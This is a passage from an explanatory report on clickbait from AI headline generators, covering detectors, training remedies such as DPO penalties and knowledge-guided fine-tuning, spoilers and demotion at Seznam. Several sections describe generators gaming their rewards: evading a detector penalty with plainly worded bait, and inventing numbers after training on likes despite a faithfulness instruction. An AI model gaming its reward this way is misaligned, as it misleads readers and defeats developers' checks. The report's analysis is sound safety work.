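| 10% | 57% | 90% | 0.70 |
| 8% | 51% | 90% | 0.65 |
| 2% | 19% | 90% | 0.32 |

As the last row shows, when a generator produces less clickbait, a larger share of the detector's alarms are false, even though the detector hasn't changed. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more clickbait.

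By the same arithmetic, Zhou's detector would have had an F1 of about 0.75 instead of 0.68 on a balanced test, which makes the apparent progress since 2017 smaller. The remaining difference from 0.91 may be partly due to easier headlines, since Michaluk and colleagues mixed the Webis tweets with headlines from other datasets.

### Four detectors that disagreed

A detector can score well by reproducing the labels in its own dataset, even if those labels don't capture what people mean by clickbait. In their third study, Molina and colleagues compared four existing detectors on the same 371 headlines, collected from reliable and unreliable news sources. Two of the detectors had learned from human labels and two from labels based on the outlet. On their own data, the detectors were 93%, 93%, 90% and 96% accurate.

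All four gave the same label to only 175 headlines (47%), marking 139 as clickbait and 36 as not clickbait. If each had flagged headlines at random at its usual rate, all four would have agreed on about 20%.

All four detectors agreed on 47% of the headlines, far fewer than their accuracy figures suggest. Their error rates add up to 28%, so if they had all been that accurate by one shared definition of clickbait, they would have agreed on at least 72%. Given how often each pair disagreed, the four could be at most about 82% accurate on average, whichever labels are counted as correct.

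Pairs of detectors agreed on 64% to 78% of the headlines. This corresponds to a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.34, so the detectors agreed with one another about as much as the Webis crowd workers did (0.36).

The detectors disagreed partly because they had learned different definitions. The two trained on human labels agreed 78% of the time, more than any other pair. The two trained on outlet labels agreed only 64% of the time, perhaps because their creators had chosen different outlets. A shared definition should therefore help. Mordecki and colleagues' strict rules produced consistent labels, and a detector trained on those labels reached an F1 of 0.84.

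But detectors can agree and still be wrong. All four failed to flag "Greatest Military Coup Ever Could Now Be Underway on U.S. Soil", which most definitions that cover exaggeration would count as clickbait. Newer language models would probably agree more often because they learn from similar text, but they could also make the same mistakes. Molina and colleagues recommend comparing a detector's results with human judgments and other measures of clickbait, as well as with its own test labels.

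### Testing a detector on a generator's headlines

A detector that works on headlines written by editors may fail on generated ones. *A Novel Contrastive Learning Method for Clickbait Detection on RoCliCo* warns that its scores probably won't carry over to news sources missing from the training data, and a generator is also a new source. Generators also repeat themselves, so if the detector misjudges a word the generator uses often, such as "shocking", the error can affect a large share of the output.

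Chawla and colleagues tested their detector's stability by adding typing errors, removing words and substituting others. These tests are useful for text from the web, but text generators rarely make typing errors. A more relevant test for generated text would change what a headline reveals while keeping its style, for example by replacing "votes to close the old pool" with "votes on the future of the old pool".

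The main test needs a random sample of headlines that the generator wrote for real articles, so that clickbait is as common as in normal use. Several people should rate how much each headline seems to bait before they see the article, then judge it again with the article, which can reveal an unsupported claim or a missing fact. Mixing in headlines by editors and the reference model, without telling the judges which is which, would show whether training changed anything.

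Judging only the headlines that the detector flags would measure its precision but not its recall. Suppose the generator writes 10,000 headlines, one in ten is clickbait, and the detector performs like Michaluk and colleagues' hybrid. It would pass about 8,400 headlines, about 104 of them clickbait. If people checked 500 of these 8,400 at random, they would find about six pieces of clickbait. With so few, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 96%. Checking more of the passed headlines would narrow this range, especially those that score just below the threshold, provided the researchers correct for oversampling them.

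Developers should repeat the test whenever they retrain the generator, because its wording may have changed. If they also use a detector during training, they need human judges or a separate detector for the test, since the generator may have learned to write clickbait that the first one misses.

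## Keeping a headline generator engaging without clickbait

When a detector shows that a generator has drifted towards clickbait, its developers can change its instructions, its training or the way it picks each word. Researchers have tried all three but have rarely compared them on the same headlines, and most of their evidence comes from ratings or software scores rather than live tests.

### Instructions in the prompt

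The easiest remedy is to tell the model what to avoid, for example with "State the main fact, and don't imply anything the article doesn't support." This takes no data or training, and a publisher can reword the instruction in minutes.

Plain instructions tend to produce dull headlines. In Sudhir's slides, a model with no training on clicks scored only 12–25% for catchiness. Asking for more engaging text helps, but it can also make the text more politically divisive. In *Balancing Engagement and Polarization*, a study of political slant rather than clickbait, Cheng, Ofek and Yoganarasimhan (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rewrite 13,508 *New York Times* articles to be more engaging. The same model scored each version from 1 to 10. The average engagement score rose from 7.68 to 8.99, and the average score for polarisation (political divisiveness) rose from 5.53 to 5.89.

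Cheng and colleagues also asked ChatGPT to balance engagement against polarisation, but the output changed little when they varied the weight given to each. A publisher can therefore state a preference in an instruction but has little control over how far the model follows it.

Instructions offer even less protection if developers then train the model on clicks or likes. El and Zou told their models to stay faithful to the facts, yet Qwen's posts contained more invented numbers after training. The prompt included the instruction throughout, but the training rewarded only likes and did not penalize the model for breaking it.

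### A stronger pull towards the reference model

Developers who train with DPO can raise β, which sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the one it started from. Each value they try requires another training run but no new data.

The trouble is that β restrains good and bad changes alike. Suppose that headlines with "shocking" win 62% of their comparisons, and so do headlines that name the place where the story happened. Before training, 0.7% of headlines contain "shocking" and 10% name the place. If training reaches the theoretical optimum, the shares become:

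| β | Headlines with "shocking" | Headlines that name the place |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44% | 92% |
| 0.2 | 7% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 22% |

Doubling β from 0.1 to 0.2 removes most of the drift towards "shocking", but also much of the gain in useful detail. No value of β can keep the detail and prevent the drift, because both features win equally often. *From What Works to Why It Works* makes a similar point, that β limits how far the model moves from the reference model but not in which direction.

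A strong pull toward the reference model also preserves any clickbait that model already writes. Developers can reduce this by using a reference model that writes plainer headlines, such as one fine-tuned on headlines that editors approved.

### Subtracting a detector's score

A more direct remedy is to make clickbait lower the reward. The developers run a detector on each headline and subtract its score:

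new reward = click reward − λ × clickbait score

Here λ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty requires a detector that works on the generator's own headlines, and it covers only what that detector can recognise.

An invented example shows how a generator can avoid most of the penalty and still bait readers. Let λ be 1 and β be 0.1. Suppose that using "shocking" raises the click reward by 0.47 and the clickbait score by 0.5. Using the word then lowers the reward after the penalty by 0.03, so training makes it slightly rarer. Suppose also that withholding the main fact in plain language, as in "Council decides future of old pool", raises the click reward by 0.3 but the clickbait score by only 0.05. This raises the reward after the penalty by 0.25. If 5% of headlines withheld the main fact before training, about 39% would do so at the optimum, compared with 51% without the penalty.

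In this example the penalty stops the drift towards "shocking" but barely affects the withholding. A developer who looked only at the detector's scores would think the problem was nearly solved. The generator could also switch to sensational phrases missing from the detector's training data, or make false claims in a sober style. A larger λ doesn't fix these gaps, and it makes the detector's false alarms do more harm. If the detector wrongly flags numbers or the word "you" as clickbait, training will remove them from honest headlines too.

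Developers can have people label the new headlines and retrain the detector on them, but with further training the generator may then produce clickbait that the retrained detector misses. Wang, Sudhir and Zhou tested a direct clickbait penalty as an alternative to their own method and found that it did not improve every measure at once. Their abstract doesn't list the measures that failed to improve, so the penalty may still have reduced clickbait while making the headlines less appealing.

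### Rewarding faithfulness and variety

A clickbait penalty is harder to evade if it depends on the article. Researchers were already trying to balance engagement with faithfulness to the article in 2020. *Attractive or Faithful?* (2020) describes a generator trained to write popular headlines while keeping the article's meaning, to avoid clickbait. *The Style-Content Duality of Attractiveness* (2020) describes one designed to keep the headline consistent with the article, though according to the paper, some of its headlines can still be clickbait.

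The best evidence for a faithfulness check is the Baidu experiment, in which the headlines' agreement with their articles collapsed without the check. Chen and colleagues call the check a hard constraint, but the system penalizes headlines that fail it rather than rejecting them. It adds 1 point to a headline's reward if a program judges the headline consistent with the article and safe, and a penalty if not. A high enough click score could therefore outweigh a failed check. Chen and colleagues limit this risk by capping the click score. Rejecting every headline that fails the check would remove the risk, except when the program misjudges a headline.

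Advertisers have the same problem with repetitive headlines. *Beyond Quality* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a generator trained at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network also known as RedNote, to write several headlines for each advertisement. The reward is the average of the scores for variety, faithfulness, predicted clicks, number of headlines and correct formatting. In live use, the system raised the click-through rate by 1.4% and the value to advertisers by 4.0%.

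Removing the faithfulness score from this reward lowered measured faithfulness only from 76.7 to 75.1, a much smaller drop than at Baidu. Predicted clicks were only one of the five scores, so training may have pushed the generator less toward misrepresenting the advertisement. The two companies also measured faithfulness differently.

Rewarding variety keeps headlines from all sounding the same, but it can also encourage clickbait. The variety score increases when a set of headlines covers more of 16 styles, each defined by its directness, its use of emojis and one of four rhetorical types. One of those types is exaggeration, so a set can score higher by including headlines that exaggerate.

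### Training on reasons as well as results

Wang, Sudhir and Zhou designed knowledge-guided fine-tuning to change what the generator learns from a win. Ordinary training shows the generator which headline readers preferred and leaves it to find any pattern that fits. Their method supplies tested explanations along with the pairs. *From What Works to Why It Works* describes four steps:

1. **Propose.** A language model that reasons before answering reads a small batch of preference pairs and suggests why the winners won. Each suggestion is a hypothesis about readers in general.
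2. **Validate.** The researchers test each hypothesis by its effect on the quality of generated headlines across the whole range of training data, and drop those that don't help.
3. **Search.** A search program looks for the set of hypotheses that works best together.
4. **Condition.** The researchers fine-tune the generator with the chosen set, which they call K, as part of what the model takes into account when it writes.

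Validation matters because a language model can produce an explanation for any result, including one due to luck. It could easily explain why the second of Upworthy's two death-penalty headlines won, although that headline led by only seven clicks. An explanation that fits one lucky win will usually fail when the researchers test it on thousands of other headlines.

The search is a separate step because the best individual hypotheses may not make the best set. Two may be nearly identical or have opposite effects on the generator. Trying every set is impractical, since even 20 hypotheses can form more than a million sets.

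Suppose a hypothesis is that headlines do better when they identify the people affected. For the pool article, "Daily swimmers will lose the old pool in March" should then beat "Shocking decision on the old pool". Training a generator with this hypothesis provides an explanation for many wins that doesn't involve the word "shocking". This may be why the method reduced clickbait, hyperbole and the narrowing of vocabulary, although Wang, Sudhir and Zhou targeted none of them directly.

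Human judges preferred the knowledge-guided headlines 38% of the time and the headlines from standard fine-tuning 31.5% of the time, a statistically significant but modest difference. The other 30.5% presumably went to a third option, such as the original headline. When judges picked a headline from one of the two generators, they picked the knowledge-guided one about 55% of the time.

Press reports give a larger figure, 44%, because they describe an earlier version of the research. According to ScienceBlog's *AI That Asks “Why” Writes Better Headlines*, about 150 participants chose the knowledge-guided headline as the best 44% of the time, and chose the standard AI headline and the human original around 30% of the time each. In December 2025 the paper was called *Why it Works*. The abstract now appears under the new title and gives 38% without explaining the change, so 38% is the figure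 to cite.

The gains were largest when training data was scarce. Sudhir's slides report much higher engagement performance when training on only 25% of the A/B tests. This makes sense because chance patterns are easier to mistake for real ones in a small dataset, and a few validated hypotheses leave the generator less to infer from individual words. The result is encouraging for smaller publishers, who run far fewer tests than Upworthy did.

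Wang, Sudhir and Zhou also tried other sources of knowledge, including human expertise, a language model's own ideas without any test data, and four existing programs for generating hypotheses. None of them improved every measure. Good advice about headlines therefore doesn't seem to be enough, and matching the advice to the publisher's own readers probably matters too.

The method could still produce clickbait, because a hypothesis can pass validation by making headlines more attractive, whether or not they still inform the reader. The abstract gives curiosity gaps as an example of a hypothesis that K can contain, and withholding information did win clicks in many Upworthy tests. Training on K could then lead the generator to withhold the main fact in plain, varied language, which a count of sensational phrases would miss. An editor can guard against this by reading the hypotheses before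 training, since they are written in ordinary words. A reward model is harder to check because its preferences are encoded in billions of parameters.

The human evaluation also measured which headlines people chose when asked, not which ones they clicked. ScienceBlog reports that participants found standard AI headlines catchy but suspicious. People who distrust a headline may still click it, so the preferred headlines won't necessarily get more clicks in a live test.

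### Training on two objectives at once

If engagement and restraint conflict, developers can train on both and choose how much weight to give each. Cheng and colleagues did this with multi-objective DPO, a version of DPO for several aims. They used it to rewrite whole articles, with low polarisation as the second aim. Their results concern slant, but the method could use a measure of clickbait in place of polarisation.

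They started with Meta's Llama 3 and trained it in three stages:

1. They fine-tuned it on GPT-4o-mini's more engaging rewrites. The result was the reference model.
2. They trained a copy on pairs of rewrites in which the less polarising text was the winner. Comparing this copy's probabilities with the reference model's gives every text a score for low polarisation.
3. They trained the final model on pairs in which the more engaging text was the winner, and used the score from the second stage to adjust the loss.

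The adjusted loss for each pair is:

loss = −log σ( (d − w_p × m) / w_e )

- d is the quantity inside the ordinary DPO loss, which grows as the model comes to favour the more engaging text.
- m is the more engaging text's score for low polarisation minus the other text's score.
- w_e and w_p are the weights on engagement and low polarisation, which add up to 1.

This is ordinary DPO when w_p is zero. Suppose instead that both weights are 0.5, and that d is zero, as it is at the start of training. If the more engaging text is also more polarising, with m at −2, the expression in the outer brackets is 2 and the loss is 0.13. If the more engaging text is less polarising, with m at 2, the expression is −2 and the loss is 2.13. Training gives about seven times as much weight to the second pair, so the model learns mostly from texts that are engaging without being divisive.

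Cheng and colleagues compared this model with one trained only for engagement. Google's Gemini scored the new versions of 983 test articles alongside the originals, on a scale from 1 to 10:

| Training | Change in engagement | Change in polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement only | +2.57 | +1.75 |
| Engagement and low polarisation, weighted equally | +2.13 | +0.80 |

The second objective removed more than half of the rise in polarisation and reduced the gain in engagement by about a sixth. Evaluations by people and by another language model gave similar results. The test set originally had 1,181 articles, but the results exclude those for which the models failed to produce usable versions.

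The model could reduce polarisation with little loss of engagement by cutting features that affected polarisation much more than engagement. Provocative language, for example, had a correlation of 0.68 with polarisation but only 0.24 with engagement. This approach may not work as well for clickbait. If a headline wins clicks because it leaves out the main fact, restoring the fact loses the extra clicks.

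The weights give only rough control. Cheng and colleagues trained nine models with polarisation weights from 0.1 to 0.9. As the weight rose, the polarisation score fell by about 0.6 points and the engagement score by about 1.1, so raising it reduced engagement more than polarisation. Changing the reference model had a bigger effect. When they started from a model trained to write less polarising articles, the two-objective model scored 0.78 points below the originals on polarisation and about the same on engagement.

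The training pairs may also exaggerate the problem the method solves. GPT-4o-mini wrote both texts in each engagement pair, one more engaging than the original article and one less. The more engaging versions averaged 5.89 for polarisation and the less engaging ones 3.09, so training on these pairs rewards divisive writing even if readers don't like it. The main comparison also leaves out the reference model, which already wrote engaging articles. Some of the benefit may come from staying closer to that model, which a larger β could also achieve.

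A model trained to limit slant can still write headlines that are closer to clickbait, as one published example shows. The original headline stated that the US Capitol lacked coronavirus tests for returning senators while the White House tested many people around President Trump. The model trained only for engagement kept that headline. The two-objective model replaced it with "Capitol's Testing Dilemma: Senators Left in the Dark While the White House Shines". Gemini rated the new article no more polarising than the original, but its headline is vaguer and more dramatic.

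To adapt the method, a publisher could take the engagement pairs from its A/B tests, but it would also need people to read each article and judge which of two headlines is less clickbaity. The method would still miss any kind of clickbait that these people didn't recognise, just as a detector penalty misses what the detector doesn't recognise.

### Steering each word

Guided decoding changes a generator's word choices as it writes, without retraining it. Before each word, the generator assigns a probability to every candidate word. A second program, the guide, estimates how likely the headline is to end up free of clickbait if each word comes next. The system multiplies each word's probability by the guide's estimate for that word, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

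| Candidate | Generator's probability | Non-clickbait score | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word A | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Word B | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Word C | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

The products add up to 0.60, so dividing each by 0.60 gives the new probabilities. The probability of word A, which the guide scores as likely to lead to clickbait, falls from 30% to 5%.

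This rule comes from FUDGE, an earlier method for controlling text. Aperstein and colleagues use a gentler version with two guides. One estimates how much the headline so far resembles clickbait. The other detects ten devices, such as questions and emotional language, and a user can encourage, ignore or discourage each one. Their rule multiplies a word's probability by:

exp( λ_pos × device score − λ_neg × clickbait score )

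The two λ values set the strength of each guide. In the example above, if the clickbait scores are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.4, λ_neg is 1 and the device guide is off, the new probabilities are 0.17, 0.64 and 0.19. Word A keeps more than half of its original probability. With λ_neg at 1, the clickbait guide can change the odds between two words by a factor of at most 2.7, though small shifts can add up over a whole headline. It would need a λ_neg of about 2.7 to shift the odds between words A and B as far as plain multiplication does.

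A guide has to judge headlines before they are finished, which most detectors aren't trained to do. Aperstein and colleagues therefore trained their guides on every beginning of each headline, as well as the full headline. They gave each beginning the full headline's label, and gave very short ones less weight because the first two or three words reveal little.

The method suits a publisher that can't afford to retrain its generator or wants to adjust the strength of the control for each headline. It needs access to the generator's word probabilities, which many commercial services restrict. It is also slower, because the guides must score many candidates for every word. With 50 candidates per word, a 15-word headline would need 750 scores from each guide.

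The evaluation was limited. On synthetic test headlines, the clickbait guide had an AUROC above 0.99, meaning it scored a randomly chosen clickbait headline higher than a randomly chosen neutral one more than 99% of the time. But the test used the same mix of Reuters headlines and machine-written clickbait as the training data, so the guide could have separated them by style alone. Aperstein and colleagues demonstrated the full system with only five example rewrites, without human judgements or a live test.

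Even those examples are mixed. One neutral headline reported that Lockheed Martin, a defence company, had won a $450 million Pentagon contract. With the clickbait guide on, the system wrote "Lockheed Martin Lands Lucrative Pentagon Deal: But at What Cost to Taxpayers?", which drops the amount and hints at a scandal. Without the guide, the rewrite at least kept the $450 million. A headline about a government dispute over encryption became "Behind Closed Doors: The Apple Case Reveals a Deepening Divide Over Encryption Secrets", which adds secrecy that the original didn't mention.

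The guides' training may explain these results. The device guide was trained only on clickbait examples of each device, so when it encourages a device, it steers the generator towards clickbait while the other guide steers it away. Neither guide takes the article as input, so neither can check whether the article supports "at what cost".

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it needs | What it achieved | Where it fell short |
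|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | Only the model | More engaging articles | Slant rose, and changing the stated weights had little effect |
| Larger β | A training run for each value | Less change of every kind, by calculation | Holds back useful changes too |
| Detector penalty | A detector that works on generated headlines | Some measures may have improved, but not all at once | Can miss plainly worded bait |
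| Faithfulness check in the reward | The article and a program to compare it with the headline | Far better agreement with the article at Baidu | Can pass a headline that omits the main fact |
| Knowledge-guided fine-tuning | A/B tests and a reasoning model | 38% preference against 31.5%, with less clickbait | Modest advantage, and K may include curiosity gaps |
| Multi-objective DPO | Pairs judged on both aims | Polarisation rose by 0.80 instead of 1.75 | Tested on slant in articles, not on clickbait |
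| Guided decoding | Guides and access to word probabilities | Five example rewrites | Some rewrites still bait |

The faithfulness check has the clearest causal evidence, and knowledge-guided fine-tuning has the best evidence from human judges. They address different faults, so a developer could reasonably use both, with an editor reading the hypotheses. But there seems to be no published test of the combination, and neither method guarantees that a headline gives the main fact.

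### A check before release

Since every remedy has gaps, developers need to test the finished generator in several ways. They should set a pass mark for each test in advance and not release the generator if it fails any, because a good result on clicks shouldn't make up for a bad one on faithfulness. It makes sense to start with the tests that are easiest to run.

**Phrase frequencies.** The developers give the same articles to the reference model and the new generator, then compare how often every word and short phrase appears. They don't rely on a fixed list of clickbait phrases because the generator may have found new ones. They need about 3,300 headlines from each model to have an 80% chance of noticing that a word has doubled from 0.7% to 1.4% of headlines. Among thousands of words, some will appear to change by chance, so the developers should recheck suspicious words on new articles.

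Sudhir's slides suggest measuring vocabulary range by how much of the text the five most common words take up and how many rarer words have disappeared. The samples being compared must be the same size, because a smaller one contains less repetition. When Wang, Yan and colleagues stopped rewarding their generator for writing the requested number of headlines, a standard measure of varied wording rose from 52.9 to 84.1, probably because the generator wrote fewer headlines.

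**Faithfulness to the article.** People should read a random sample of headlines with their articles and judge separately whether the article supports everything the headline implies and whether the headline gives the main fact. Software can run the first check on more headlines, but it may pass "Council decides future of old pool", which is true but omits what the council decided. For comparison, Cheng and colleagues checked all 983 generated articles in their test by hand and found unsupported or nonsensical content in 3%.

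In a blind test, readers see headlines for the same article by the new generator, the reference model and an editor, in random order and without labels. They choose the headline that would make them open the article, then read it and choose the headline that described it best. The second question can expose headlines that are attractive but misleading. The test needs roughly 800 choices to have an 80% chance of detecting a 55% preference for one of two headlines, which is about the advantage that Wang, Sudhir and Zhou found. It needs more if each person makes many choices.

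Measuring a headline's engagement takes a live test, because a language model can't stand in for readers. Jung and An found that even Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.6 percentage points less accurate than a simple classifier trained on past clicks at predicting which Upworthy headline won. They also cite a study of 183 changes tested on Upworthy's data, in which effects measured offline only weakly matched those on real readers.

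Baidu's system tests new headlines cautiously by keeping the original among the candidates and showing each new headline to a limited number of visitors. As clicks arrive, it calculates the probability that the new headline beats the original. It permanently drops clear losers and keeps clear winners. But Chen and colleagues base this decision on clicks alone, so a misleading headline could win.

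A publisher should also measure what happens after the click, including shares, complaints and reading time per opened article. Total reading time can be misleading because it can rise while readers spend less time on each article, as may have happened at Baidu. To find out whether readers come back, the publisher has to keep each reader on one generator for several months.

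## Correcting or demoting clickbait after it is written

Social networks and news apps mostly show headlines that other organisations wrote, so they can't retrain the generator or instruct the writer. They can add the missing fact, reword the headline or show it to fewer people. A browser tool can do the same for one reader, and an editor can correct a draft before publishing it.

### Supplying the missing fact

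A spoiler is a short text that supplies the information a clickbait headline withholds. People wrote spoilers by hand before researchers automated the job, on social media accounts such as @SavedYouAClick. Woźny and Lango (2024), in *Generating clickbait spoilers with an ensemble of large language models*, use three types from earlier work by Hagen and colleagues:

- **Phrase:** "You're missing this major way to save money" needs only "promotional code".
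- **Passage:** A headline about a "big surprise" near the pyramids needs a longer answer, that scientists had found the remains of a busy port and a barracks.
- **Several parts:** A headline about what happens to people who don't brush their teeth needs a list, including bad breath, bleeding gums and heart disease.

In 2023, SemEval, a yearly series of language-processing contests, ran a shared task on spoiling clickbait. Teams predicted which type of spoiler a post needed, then produced the spoiler. According to Michaluk and colleagues, the dataset has about 4,000 posts, with some spoilers copied from the articles and others written in people's own words.

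Hagen and colleagues had already compared 20 ways of producing spoilers. The two best used encoders to find where the answer starts and ends in the article, and copied the text between. This can work when the spoiler is a phrase or a passage, but not when its parts are spread across the article, such as ten habits of happy people described in ten different paragraphs.

Woźny and Lango therefore added language models that write the spoiler. For the headline "What the council just decided about the old pool", their best system would work like this (the candidate spoilers are invented):

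1. Vicuna, an open language model, turns the headline into a question: "What did the council decide about the old pool?"
2. The system receives the spoiler type as an input, here a phrase.
3. An encoder called DeBERTa copies a candidate from the article, "to close it in March". A fine-tuned Vicuna writes another, "£2 million".
4. A ranking program reads the question, the article and each candidate, then keeps the candidate it expects to score higher, ideally "to close it in March".

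For spoilers with several parts, three fine-tuned language models write the candidates instead. Using more than one model helps because they fail on different headlines. For "Agency might plant a garden on the moon", DeBERTa correctly copied "NASA" while Vicuna wrote "lunar sunlight", but only Vicuna got the ten habits right. The ranking program chose the correct answer both times.

### Grading a spoiler

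The main metric is BLEU, which measures how many of a spoiler's words and two-, three- and four-word sequences also appear in a reference spoiler. The table gives scores out of 100.

| Spoiler type | DeBERTa alone | Best combined system |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase | 56.0 | 65.3 |
| Passage | 20.1 | 30.3 |
| Several parts | 2.1 | 28.6 |

A high BLEU score doesn't mean that the spoiler is right. Suppose that the reference is "to close it in March" and a system writes "to close it in May". Four of its five words match, as do three of its four pairs, two of its three triples and one of its two runs of four. BLEU is the geometric mean of these shares:

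BLEU = 100 × (4/5 × 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2)^(1/4) ≈ 67

An answer with the wrong month therefore scores slightly above the best system's average score for phrases. "Shutting the pool" is correct but scores 0 because it shares no words with the reference.

Woźny and Lango also used two measures that penalize different wording less. METEOR, which can match related words, rose from 0.398 for DeBERTa alone to 0.532 for the best system. BERTScore, which compares embeddings, rose only from 0.894 to 0.911. BERTScore seems to be poor at separating good spoilers from bad ones, since DeBERTa scored 0.860 even on spoilers with several parts, where its BLEU score was close to zero.

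These scores may overstate how well the system would work in practice. Woźny and Lango trained the ranking program to predict BLEU, so it picks spoilers likely to score well on the same measure used to evaluate the system. They also gave the system the spoiler type, which a browser tool would have to predict. On the other hand, the language models date from 2023, and current ones would probably write better spoilers.

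Spoiling only helps when a headline withholds a fact. An exaggerated headline such as "Catastrophe for families as council votes to close the old pool in March" leaves no obvious question to answer. Spoiling a false headline such as "Council votes to repair the old pool" is worse, because a spoiler giving the cost of repairs would come straight from the article and make the headline more convincing.

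### Rewriting the headline

An editor can put the spoiler in the headline, which turns the first pool headline into "Council votes to close the old pool in March". A language model can do this if it has the article. It can also tone down an exaggeration, for example by deleting "Catastrophe for families". Most recent experiments on rewriting concern polarisation, political bias or emotional tone, so they are mainly relevant to toning down exaggeration.

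Christoph Trattner, who leads a media research centre at the University of Bergen, described one of these studies in *Disse nyhetene klikker vi lettest på* (October 2026). The researchers analysed the headlines of more than 20,000 articles from the Danish newspaper *Ekstra Bladet*. Headlines about politics, society and war were more often negative and confrontational than those about lifestyle and entertainment. The researchers then used AI to change the emotional framing of headlines. Readers found the rewritten headlines less polarising, and their interest did not fall.

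If the result holds on live news sites, publishers could drop some inflammatory wording without losing many clicks. They might lose more by dropping clickbait, because restoring the main fact to a headline that withholds it can reduce clicks. Clickbait also doesn't necessarily increase polarisation. *The (Null) Effects of Clickbait Headlines on Polarization, Trust, and Learning* (Munger, Luca and colleagues, 2020) found that reading clickbait headlines did not affect polarisation, trust in the media or how much people remembered.

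Small wording changes may not be enough even to correct a headline's tone. Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, had a language model rewrite liberal news headlines to make them more acceptable to conservative readers. Replacing emotive words with milder synonyms had no effect on any of their measures. A second experiment changed the framing more deeply, and conservatives then rated the headlines as modestly less biased, more trustworthy and more complete.

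The deeper changes can also introduce errors. In two checks reported in *Can AI Debias the News?*, 24.0% and 38.1% of raters thought rewriting had altered factual claims. Language models' estimates of how well the rewriting worked were too high, so an editor should check each new headline against the article.

Labelling a headline as rewritten by AI may not make readers distrust it. *When AI Rewrites the News* (2026) reports an experiment with about 225 Americans in which telling people that a language model had been involved modestly raised their trust, while extreme emotional language lowered it. The participants read whole adapted articles, so the result may not carry over to headlines, but it gives publishers no reason to hide the rewriting.

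The same tools can also make headlines worse. *Negativity sells?* (Trattner, 2024) tested ChatGPT-reframed news on 300 people. Negative framing raised their willingness to pay, while positive framing had little effect. A publisher that wants revenue may therefore use a rewriting tool to add the negative tone that others want to remove.

### Lowering a headline's rank

Demotion leaves the headline as it is and shows it to fewer people. *Clickbait Mitigation in Industrial Recommender System* (Blahut, Koupil and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Czech internet company Seznam.cz tested this on its content platform, which has millions of daily users. Hundreds of professional publishers and thousands of other creators supply the articles and videos.

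The platform's recommender predicts how likely a user is to click on each item and how long the user would spend on it, then combines the two predictions into a ranking score. A separate detector reads only the title and gives it a clickbait score, c, between 0 and 1. In the simplest method, the system multiplies the ranking score by a factor that depends on c. With the settings that Seznam tested, the formula comes to:

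factor = 0.4 + 0.6 / (1 + 0.031^(1 − 5 × (c − 0.1)))

| Clickbait score | Share of the ranking score kept |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98% |
| 0.2 | 91% |
| 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.4 | 49% |
| 0.5 | 42% |
| 0.9 | 40% |

If "What the council just decided about the old pool" has a clickbait score of 0.5 and "Council votes to close the old pool in March" has 0.1, the first headline needs a ranking score about 2.3 times as high to tie with the second. The curve is steep between 0.2 and 0.4, so a writer gains a lot by toning down mild clickbait. Above 0.5 it is almost flat, so cutting the score from 0.9 to 0.6 gains almost nothing.

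Blahut and colleagues also tried three methods that change the prediction model itself:

- **Shallow tower:** During training, a small side network receives the clickbait score and accounts for the clicks that go with it. When the system ranks items, it sets that input to zero, so the bait no longer counts in an item's favour.
- **Auxiliary task:** Training includes an extra penalty for predicting many clicks on clickbait. The formula in the paper has its sign reversed and would reward such predictions, but the results suggest that the real system used the right sign.
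- **Reinforcement learning:** The system samples items from the catalogue, including ones that no user has seen, and trains the model to rank clickbait lower. A KL penalty keeps it near a frozen copy, much as β does for a headline generator.

They assigned users at random to the different versions and compared each with the existing system.

| Method | Heavy clickbait shown | Clicks | Reading or viewing time | Share of clicks followed by an immediate exit |
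|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying the score | −77.9% | −2.9% | −1.5% | −3.3% |
| Shallow tower | −12.1% | −0.6% | +0.8% | −0.3% |
| Auxiliary task | −81.4% | −14.7% | +2.2% | −13.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | −43.5% | −14.6% | −3.2% | −6.1% |

Blahut and colleagues preferred multiplying the ranking score by a penalty, which removed most heavy clickbait with a small loss of clicks. This method works with any recommender, and a platform can adjust the penalty's strength without retraining. The penalty lowers an item's score by at most 60%, but it reduces heavy clickbait by more than that because users see only the top of a long list. A modest penalty can push an item below the point where most people stop scrolling.

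### Clicks or reading time

The verdict on the auxiliary task depends on the signal used to judge it. It was the best of the four by time spent, but a platform that judged it by clicks would reject it. Users clicked 14.7% less but spent 2.2% more time in total, so they spent roughly 20% longer on each item they opened (1.022 / 0.853 = 1.20). They were also less likely to leave immediately, which suggests that they would have regretted many of the lost clicks.

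Reading time can't fully replace a clickbait score. Seznam's recommender already used predicted reading time before these tests and still showed enough clickbait to need them. Blahut and colleagues found that readers quickly abandoned some clickbait articles but stayed with others. A long visit can mean that the article is good despite its poor headline, or just that the fact missing from the headline comes near the end. To tell these apart, a platform would have to ask readers whether the article was worth opening.

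### What each remedy does to the incentive to bait

Demotion gives publishers the strongest reason to stop writing clickbait. Both groups of Seznam users drew on the same catalogue, so the average heavy clickbait item lost about 78% of its views. To get as many clicks as before from the remaining 22%, it would need about 4.5 times its old click-through rate. In typical tests, withholding information gained Upworthy's headlines at most a few per cent more clicks, so clickbait caught by the detector would lose far more clicks than it gained.

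The Seznam tests could not show whether publishers would change their headlines. Only some users saw each new ranking, so any one publisher's traffic may have changed too little to notice. Publishers might also learn to write bait that the title detector misses. Facebook's 2016 system made the incentive clearer by demoting links from pages and web domains that regularly posted clickbait and lifting the penalty once they stopped.

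A spoiler reduces clicks only among readers who see it, so spoilers in a browser tool with few users won't change what publishers do. A social network that showed spoilers under every clickbait post could take away far more clicks, but it would also take them from honest headlines if it spoiled too freely. For example, "Three reasons the council is closing the old pool in March" gives the main fact, and its publisher could fairly object if the network listed the reasons underneath.

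Platforms that rewrite clickbait headlines may barely discourage publishers from writing them. If the new headline interests readers as much as the old one, a publisher loses nothing by submitting clickbait, and it gains whenever the platform misses one. Rewriting makes more sense inside a newsroom, where an editor can send the headline back and the writer can learn from the correction.

### Who pays for a mistake

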